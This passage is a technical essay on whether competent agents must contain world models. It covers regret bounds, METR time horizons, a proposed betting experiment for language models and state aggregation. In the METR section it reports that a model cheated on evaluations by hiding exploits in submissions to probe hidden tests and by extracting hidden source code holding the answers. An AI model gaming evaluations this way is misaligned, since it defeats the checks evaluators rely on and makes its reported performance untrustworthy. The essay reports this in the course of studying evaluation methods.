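The formula makes sense only for $\delta$ below one half. An agent that picks its side of every bet by tossing a coin wins half the time whatever the odds, because exactly one side wins. Even the best agent can't win more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's regret never exceeds one half. But the coin-tosser behaves the same way in every environment, so a theorem that covered $\delta = 0.5$ would have to extract a pass rate from choices that have nothing to do with the test.

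The limit doesn't work like a cliff, because the guarantee weakens steadily on the way there. In the ten-run bets, these are the values of $k$ at which an agent may favour the worse side without breaking the premise:

| $\delta$ | Bets on which the agent may favour the worse side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | $k=7$ |
| 0.4 | $k=6$ and $k=7$ |
| 0.49 | $k=4$ to $k=9$ |
| 0.5 | none of the eleven bets tells the outsider anything |

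A deterministic agent can't randomize, so even with $\delta = 0.9$ it must choose one side of each bet, and it must choose correctly when the bet is lopsided. Cifuentes notes that the limit of one half comes from his use of two-sided goals, so it remains open whether another family of goals could reveal more about a very unreliable agent that does randomize.

Nayebi's theorem has no explicit limit, but that makes no difference for the coin-tosser. The coin-tosser picks the "more than" side half the time at every $k$, so Nayebi's formula gives an estimate of exactly 0.5 for every transition. With many runs, one side of nearly every bet is much more likely to win, so the coin-tosser's average regret approaches one half, and the theorem allows an error at least that large.

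With a language model, the outsider can read the probability of each opening from the model's output probabilities, if the provider reveals them, or estimate it by asking the same question many times. A rule of always taking the likelier opening would make the choice deterministic. If the model opens on the better side 60% of the time in every bet, this rule reduces its regret on the openings from as much as 0.4 to zero. But if the model favours the worse side in even one lopsided bet, the rule raises its worst-case regret to nearly 1.

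### Do longer goals force accuracy?

When Richens and colleagues claim that long goals force even an unreliable agent to learn an accurate model, they hold $\delta$ fixed as the goals get longer. For most agents, $\delta$ would rise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

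The following calculation isn't from any of these papers, but it shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent completes each sub-goal with probability $r$, relative to the best possible agent, and that one failure ruins the whole goal. If failures are independent, then $1-\delta = r^n$, and the bound in Theorem 1 becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)\,r^n}}.$$

Greater depth makes $n-1$ larger, which helps, and $r^n$ smaller, which hurts. The two effects balance near $n = 1/(1-r)$, where the agent still succeeds a little over a third as often as the best possible one. Beyond that depth the guarantee gets worse. For a fifty-fifty transition, the best guarantees are:

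| Reliability per sub-goal, $r$ | Best depth | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.037 |
| 0.9999 | 10,001 | 0.012 |

For an agent that is 99% reliable at each sub-goal, the guaranteed error never falls below about 0.12. The permitted error is 0.39 at depth 501 and exceeds 1 at depth 1,001, which is no guarantee. An outsider can stop at depth 101, since longer goals don't improve the guarantee. To halve the guaranteed error, the agent has to fail a quarter as often at each sub-goal. An error of 0.01 requires a failure rate of about one in 14,000.

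Cifuentes's theorem is stricter for an agent that randomizes. With $r = 0.99$, regret passes one half at a depth of about 69, and beyond that depth the theorem gives no guarantee. Its best guarantee for a fifty-fifty transition is 0.28, at a depth of about 49.

These figures limit what the theorems can prove about an unreliable agent, which may contain a far more accurate world model than they can guarantee. Theorem 1 must cover the case where all of an agent's regret comes from bad opening moves. But an agent could always open on the better side and then make mistakes equally often on either side. Its regret would be high, but its opening moves would match a perfect agent's, so the outsider's estimate would be as accurate as the number of runs allows.

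The assumption that one failure makes the whole attempt fail is also too harsh for many of the bets. On the flaky test, an agent that resets when it should have rerun only wastes a move, since the goal sets no deadline. It can also lose count of its runs, provided it keeps going, because only the first ten matter. The agent loses the bet if it stops early, perhaps because it believes it has finished or has used up its budget. A language model can make this mistake, but the risk may differ between sub-goals.

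So it makes sense to separate the choice from its execution. If software carries out the runs after the model makes its opening move, execution slips no longer add to the regret, so it depends only on how well the model chose that move.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Benchmarks for long tasks seem to offer ready-made values of $n$ and $\delta$. The best known is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, and uses more than a hundred software tasks.

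Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and measures how long people take on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time a person needs to achieve a goal doesn't measure the goal's depth. The goal "eventually all the tests in the repository pass" has a depth of 1, whether it would take a person ten minutes or ten hours. A ten-run bet on the flaky test has a depth of 21, but a person could settle it within minutes if the test runs quickly. An expert may spend most of an afternoon thinking before typing a single command, and that thinking adds nothing to the depth under the theorem.

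A success rate also differs from regret, which depends on the best achievable rate. If success depends only on a fair coin flip, a 50% success rate means zero regret. People have solved METR's tasks, so the best achievable rate is presumably close to 1 for most of them. On that assumption, a model has an average regret of about one half on tasks at its 50% horizon. Cifuentes's guarantee also ends at a regret of one half, but his limit applies to every either-or bet, whereas METR's figure is an average over software tasks that contain no such bets.

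Eight runs are also weak evidence about the worst case. If a model succeeds in all eight, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row to show from run counts alone that the failure rate is below 1%, and Theorem 1 requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal in the set.

The recent figures also have problems. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it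 had tested on the same scaffold. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

In the theorem's terms, this is a dispute about which goal the agent had. An agent that steals the answer achieves the goal with no regret if the goal is "the scoring program reports success", but fails if the goal also rules out reading hidden files. Both formulas are legitimate goals, and the same runs can produce very different values of $\delta$ depending on which one the evaluator had in mind. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold may affect how often a model cheats.

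Later evaluations moved away from a single number. In September, METR (2026) gathered evidence on Claude Opus 5.5 from five difficult tasks related to AI research. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that a model's regret varies too much between tasks for any single $\delta$ to describe it. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would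 drop to about 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same rule would have predicted about 5% for the longer tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the agents are good at some kinds of task and bad at others, regardless of length. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models. If a perfect agent could complete all of these tasks, average regret would be about 0.2 on the first kind and 0.75 on the second, which is well above Cifuentes's limit. OpenAI reported these success rates itself and warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Still, the pattern resembles the 20-state experiment, where agents had low average regret but failed completely on some goals.

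The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can do. One of his reasons is that a program must be able to mark benchmark tasks as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ones. This bias matters less for the theorems, because their goals are clear-cut by definition. But it weakens any argument that infers competence at "a wide range of goals" from a long time horizon, and then infers from that competence a world model of everything the agent deals with.

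### Putting the bets to a language model

A direct test would avoid these conversions by giving a language model the bets themselves. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to agents trained on goals in temporal logic, and a similar experiment is possible with a chat model or a scaffolded agent. The design sketched below draws on their procedure and Nayebi's.

The experimenter first needs a small environment that the language model can't know from its training. It could have four states and three actions, with made-up names, randomly drawn probabilities, and every state reachable from every other. The language model isn't told the probabilities, so it explores by choosing actions and reading the results. If it makes, say, 600 moves and spreads them evenly, it tries each action in each state about 50 times. Even the best possible estimate from 50 tries would typically be off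 by about 0.05 for a transition with a probability of 0.7, so a small error in the recovered world model doesn't mean the language model has failed.

The model then places each bet in a separate copy of the conversation, made at the end of the exploration, as with Nayebi's lotteries. Counting bets, such as "at most 13 of the first 20 tries", suit a language model better than bets on streaks. It can place them well by comparing the threshold with the number of successes it expects, whereas choosing between two long streaks requires working with logarithms or very small numbers.

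With 20 tries there are 21 thresholds for each of 48 transitions, or 1,008 bets. Asking each one 50 times would take about 50,000 answers. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search can find the switch point with far fewer questions, about five per transition here. But after one wrong answer, a binary search continues in the wrong half of the remaining thresholds, and language models do make mistakes. Asking about all the thresholds and using Nayebi's formula therefore seems worth the extra questions, at least for some of the transitions.

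Regret is easy to measure in this setting because the experimenter set the probabilities and can calculate the exact odds of each side. The experimenter can therefore calculate the regret from the opening moves without playing out the bets. If the software executes the remaining moves, there is no other regret. The experimenter can report the worst case, the average and the average over the uncertain transitions, and compare each with the premise of the corresponding theorem.

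Each transition then has four numbers to compare: the true probability, the frequency the model observed while exploring, the estimate recovered from its bets, and the probability it states when asked. If the recovered estimates follow the observed frequencies, the model's choices contain what it learned. If its stated probabilities are accurate but the estimates recovered from its bets are not, the likely explanation is the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues measured in bandit games.

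A few controls would rule out simpler explanations. Swapping which opening action stands for which side would show whether the model favors one action regardless of the bet. Bets on a coin with a stated bias, the same check as for misreadings, would isolate errors caused by wording or arithmetic. The experiment should also cover several environments with identical descriptions but different probabilities, because a model that always switches sides at the midpoint would look accurate on any transition with a probability close to one half.

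If the exploration log is still in the context, the probabilities may be in the log rather than the weights, as with the notes file. To test the weights, a developer could train the model on many episodes in one environment, clear the context and then offer the bets. The agents in the 20-state experiment planned with explicit tables of probabilities, so accurate estimates from a network without such a table would be much stronger evidence that competent agents contain world models.

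Theorem 1 is proved, so the open empirical questions are how close a language model comes to meeting the theorem's regret limit and how quickly the estimates get worse when the model misses it. Varying the number of tries would help answer them. A model that compares the threshold with an expected count should handle a bet on a thousand tries about as well as one on twenty. If its answers got worse as the number of tries grew, the experimenter would have reason to suspect its reading of the bet or its arithmetic before suspecting its knowledge of the environment.

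## What the bounds still say when the state space is huge

An experimenter can test every transition in an environment with four states. A computer with fixed storage has an enormous but finite number of states, so it satisfies the finiteness premise of Theorem 1. A large state space doesn't by itself violate any of the premises, but it can leave the conclusion with very little content, as the three calculations below show. They use the papers' formulas, but most of the numbers are new.

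### Calculation 1: the number of bets

A file of 1,000 bytes has $256^{1000}$ possible contents, or about $10^{2408}$. Let the state be the file's content, and let each action overwrite one byte with a chosen value. An agent can turn any version of the file into any other in at most 1,000 moves, so this environment meets Assumption 1. Testing every transition takes on the order of $N|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^2$ bets, where $N$ is the number of tries in each bet. With a hundred tries, the numbers are:

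| Environment | States | Actions | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky test | 3 | 2 | 1,800 |
| The 20-state experiment | 20 | 5 | 200,000 |
| A million states | $10^6$ | 10 | $10^{15}$ |
| 1,000-byte file | $10^{2408}$ | 256,000 | $10^{4824}$ |

At a thousand bets per second, the million-state environment would take about 32,000 years. An outsider who knows that the environment is deterministic could finish much sooner, because the theorem's goals can name a set of next states instead of a single one. Twenty yes-or-no bets, each halving the remaining candidates, identify the next state. For ten million combinations of state and action, this takes 200 million bets, or a little over two days. This method barely helps with the file, because each of its $10^{2408}$ possible contents still needs its own bets.

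An evaluator also could not confirm the competence premise by sampling. Suppose an agent stays within the regret limit on a million bets drawn at random from the $10^{15}$. At 95% confidence, it could still break the limit on up to three bets in a million, or three billion bets in total.

A small agent can store a huge transition table if the table is regular. Every transition of the file, for example, changes the chosen byte and leaves the others the same. If the transitions had nothing in common, no network could store them. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that nobody can guarantee good performance on long tasks where learning such a model is infeasible.

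### Calculation 2: rare events

Every outcome in the file example is certain, so the error bound in Theorem 1 is zero there, however many states there are. The bound becomes a problem when probability is spread over many outcomes. At depth 101 and with $\delta = 0.5$, the permitted error for a transition probability $P$ is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/25}$, which is larger than $P$ itself whenever $P$ is below $1/26$, or about 4%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with some regret or a limited horizon may not have to learn low-probability transitions.

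The 4% figure slightly overstates how wrong the agent can be. Depth 101 allows 50 tries, and an agent that considers an event impossible always bets on "at most $k$". Its worst bet is at $k=0$, which it wins with probability $(1-P)^{50}$, so it stays within the regret limit only if $P$ is below about 2.2%. Even a perfect agent places the same bets as this one for every probability up to 1.4%.

A command that destroys a database once in a hundred runs could therefore look harmless to the outsider. Human users pose a different problem, because they can phrase a reply in thousands of ways. If each exact wording has a probability below 1%, the bound permits an estimate of zero for each, although the user is certain to send one of them. Grouping the replies helps, since "the user objects" may have a probability of 30%. The proof still holds with this kind of grouping, because every try starts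 from the same exact state and the probability is therefore the same each time.

Longer goals also reduce the permitted error, but slowly. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the permitted error drops below 100% only at a depth of about four million.

Other bets could reveal rare events at a much smaller depth. Suppose a command crashes the machine once in a thousand tries, and the machine restarts after each crash. The outsider can offer a choice between a crash on the first try and $m$ failures of the flaky test in a row. The probability of five failures is 0.0024 and that of six is 0.0007, so an optimal agent bets on the failures at $m=5$ and on the crash at $m=6$. These two choices show that the probability of a crash lies between those numbers, at a depth of only 13. With $\delta = 0.5$, the range is wider, with an upper end about 13 times its lower end. The premise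 of Theorem 1 covers these bets too, so it can require more knowledge of rare events than the stated error bound suggests. This method works only if the environment contains another chance event for comparison.

### Calculation 3: an average over impossible transitions

Nayebi's Theorem 1 limits the average error over all combinations of state, action and next state. For any state and action, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so the average probability is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$. Guessing zero for every probability therefore gives an average error of $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, which is one third for the flaky test and one in a million for an environment with a million states. The theorem adds information only if its bound is lower than $1/|\mathcal{S}|$.

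The bound's regret term is never smaller than the average regret, so with a million states the average regret must be below one in a million.

An agent that knows nothing about the environment can meet even that requirement. It always bets on "at most $k$" and then acts at random until it has completed the tries. For impossible transitions, this bet is always correct. For a transition with probability $P$, its regret averaged over $k$ is less than $P$, so its average over the whole table is less than $1/|\mathcal{S}|$. The theorem is correct about this agent, but when the outsider applies Nayebi's formula to its bets, the recovered "world model" is a guess of zero for every transition.

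The remaining terms of the bound impose further conditions:

- One term reflects the uncertainty of chance events. If each action has five equally likely results and $\gamma = 0.25$, it falls below $1/|\mathcal{S}|$ after about 48 tries. In the simplified version of the bound, which replaces this term with $t_\gamma/\sqrt{N}$, the same would take three trillion tries.
- The leftover constants in the proof add up to $3.5/N$. With a million states, each bet would need more than 3.5 million tries, which means a depth of over seven million.

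The requirement of 3.5 million tries is mostly an artefact of the proof. Bets on an impossible transition are never close, and the formula can't return a negative probability. A proof that treated these transitions separately could therefore drop the constants for them. The requirement on regret is not an artefact, as the example of the ignorant agent shows.

A better evaluation would average the error only over transitions that can happen. Nayebi's proof bounds the error for each transition before averaging, so it also bounds the average over this smaller set. In the 20-state experiment, each action had at most five possible results. Guessing a probability of zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05 over all combinations, but at least 0.2 over the possible ones. The most experienced agents' error of 0.031 is below both figures.

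### Grouping states

One way to shrink the state space is to group similar states and treat each group as a single state. This worked for the flaky test because every session in the "ready" group had the same pass rate. But *The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that grouping destroys the Markov property for most transition tables, though the coarse model may still be the most useful one for a given purpose.

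*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states and deterministic actions. If two of the states are merged and the agent has been acting at random, one action appears to succeed half the time. An observer who remembers the previous state and action may be able to predict the result with certainty. But if the agent has since repeated another action many times, the observer must remember what happened before the repetitions, so no fixed amount of memory is always enough.

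A coarse transition may not have a single true probability for the outsider to recover. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines this probability as a weighted average over the merged states, so different weights give different coarse models of the same environment.

In the proof's bets, the agent can choose the weights. Suppose the agent in the flaky test example can now see the cache and either clear it or let it go stale. The test passes 90% of the time with a clean cache and 50% with a stale one, but the outsider's bets refer only to "ready", not to the state of the cache. If the agent has bet on many passes, it clears the cache before each run. If it has bet on few, it lets the cache go stale. With a hundred runs, either side of the bet wins at least 98% of the time for every $k$ from 60 to 80. An agent with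 a regret of 0.02 could switch sides anywhere in that range, so the outsider might record any pass rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

Merging states adds only a limited amount of error, however. Let $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest pass rates among the merged states. If the agent chooses the "at most $k$" side, that side must have reasonable odds at the lowest pass rate. If it chooses the "more than $k$" side, that side must have reasonable odds at the highest. The rest of the original proof then holds, provided the agent can still return to the group for each try, and the estimate lies between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, to within the usual error. So if the merged states' pass rates differ by two percentage points, merging adds at most two points to the error.

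Merging only states that have the same expected rewards and transition probabilities avoids the problem entirely. Researchers call this bisimulation, and Allen and colleagues describe it as very restrictive. If one of the available commands prints a file, two machines whose copies of that file differ by a single character can't be merged, though billions of configurations might be if the only commands are "rerun" and "reset".

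Allen and colleagues also train networks to find suitable groupings. In a 6×6 grid that the agent saw only as images, the learned representation worked as well as features supplied by an expert. But their theory assumes that each observation identifies the underlying state, and terminal output usually doesn't identify it.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that groups without the Markov property can also be good enough for choosing actions, provided that they determine the best action and the expected value. An agent can then perform well while ignoring every difference within a group, which weakens the inference from competence to a detailed world model.

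### Claiming only what the tasks test

Nayebi accepts this limit, writing that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The bounds in his Theorems 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the number of states. They average over whatever histories and forecast questions the evaluator chooses, such as questions about the next command in real coding sessions. His Theorem 1 doesn't require both clear yeses and clear noes to occur, which is why the ignorant agent does so well there.

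With this approach, the size of the state space matters less than how the evaluator distributes the questions. Nayebi's Corollary 3 divides them into blocks by subject. Let $p_i$ be the share of questions in block $i$. Then the probability that the agent's memory confuses two histories on which a question from that block demands opposite, confident answers is at most

$$\frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}.$$

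Here the average regret $\bar\delta$ covers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose $\bar\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. If 90% of the questions concern test results, the bound for that block is 0.03. If 1% concern deleting data, the bound for that block is 3, which guarantees nothing. An evaluator who cares about deletion therefore has to ask about it often or report the regret for that block separately.

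For a language model, this supports a claim such as "it can predict the results of common commands in ordinary repositories". That claim is much weaker than "it has a model of the computer", but an evaluator can check it with a feasible number of questions.

### Partial world models

Khetarpal and colleagues restrict the claim in advance to actions that have their intended effects. They define an *intent* as a probability distribution over the courses of events that an action is supposed to produce in a given state. If the actual distribution is close enough to the intended one, the state-action pair is an *affordance*. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

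The actions are whole manoeuvres, such as moving an orange block to a certain place, and a ready-made controller carries them out. In the proof's temporal logic, "Move the red block from x to y" becomes two sub-goals in sequence: take that action, then be in a state where the red block is at y. So the "language-conditioned intents" in the theorem are logical formulas rather than sentences, and the proof doesn't involve a language model.

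Theorem 1 of that paper relaxes the original competence premise. The agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by more than $\zeta$ on some tasks, as long as the probability of this on any given task is at most $\eta$. (The paper writes $\delta$ for $\eta$, and $\zeta$ is a plain difference in probability, not a fraction.) For bets with $N$ tries, let

$$\phi = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{N(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

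According to the proof, the estimate is too high by more than $\phi + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\rho^{N\varepsilon}/(1-\rho)$, and the same limit applies to estimates that are too low. With a hundred tries, $\zeta = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, there is at most a 2.8% chance that the estimate is too high by more than 0.11. The theorem as stated uses $n$ for the depth, but in the proof $n$ is the number of tries and the depth is $2n+1$. For a given depth, $\phi$ is therefore about 1.4 times as large as the theorem's statement implies.

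The result depends on the strong assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. Suppose an agent believes the flaky test passes half the time, when the true rate is 0.7. In the hundred-run bets, it exceeds a limit of $\zeta = 0.2$ at all 19 values of $k$ from 50 to 68. If each bet independently had a 19% chance of failure, the probability that all 19 would fail is about one in fifty trillion. Yet a single false belief causes all of these failures. The assumption therefore nearly excludes false beliefs, which are what an outsider would most want to detect.

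The restriction to affordances reduces the number of transitions. In an environment with a million states and ten actions, a thousand affordances leave a billion transitions instead of ten trillion, which is still a large number because the model must cover every possible next state. The restriction also excludes actions that regularly misfire. A command that unexpectedly deletes files is not an affordance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows what it does.

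Theorem 2 is about how useful a partial model is and doesn't show that an agent must have one. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of four actions, and a search tries random sequences until it finds the right one. With 100 actions to choose from, this takes 100 million attempts on average. Limiting the search to five feasible actions reduces the average to 625, but if those five omit a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try actions that aren't on the list, at a rate drawn at random before each attempt. For sequences of $L$ actions, this takes at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many attempts as the best fixed rate. If the list of five contains every necessary action, the search would therefore need no more than about 19,000 attempts on average.

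In the experiments with coloured blocks, the language model that predicts the result of each move also lists the feasible moves, using rules in the prompt such as "a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it". The search algorithm chooses the moves. The task was to move the blocks close to each other, and the search could run at most four simulations. These are averages over four runs:

| Blocks | Moves the search considers | Search score | Simulations needed | Steps to finish |
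|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all | 0.0 | more than 4 | more than 10 |
| 3 | those the language model lists | 3.75 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 3 | those a correct program lists | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | all | 0.09 | more than 4 | more than 10 |
| 5 | those the language model lists | 0.22 | 2.2 | 5 |

The filter didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, since the three-block task took 43 calls with it and 40 without. When the researchers carried out the chosen moves in the simulator, the filter raised the average reward from 0.79 to 1.56 with five blocks and from −0.84 to 0.21 with seven. The seven-block results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.62 for the filtered search.

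These scores measure the performance of the whole search, not the accuracy of the language model's predictions. With only four simulations, a search that considers every move could easily miss the reward even if each prediction were correct. In a separate test that replaced the language model with a perfect simulator, wrong lists of feasible moves were enough to make the search fail. The improvement may therefore come mostly from having fewer moves to try. It isn't evidence that the language model can predict the transition probabilities accurately, even for the moves it lists as feasible.
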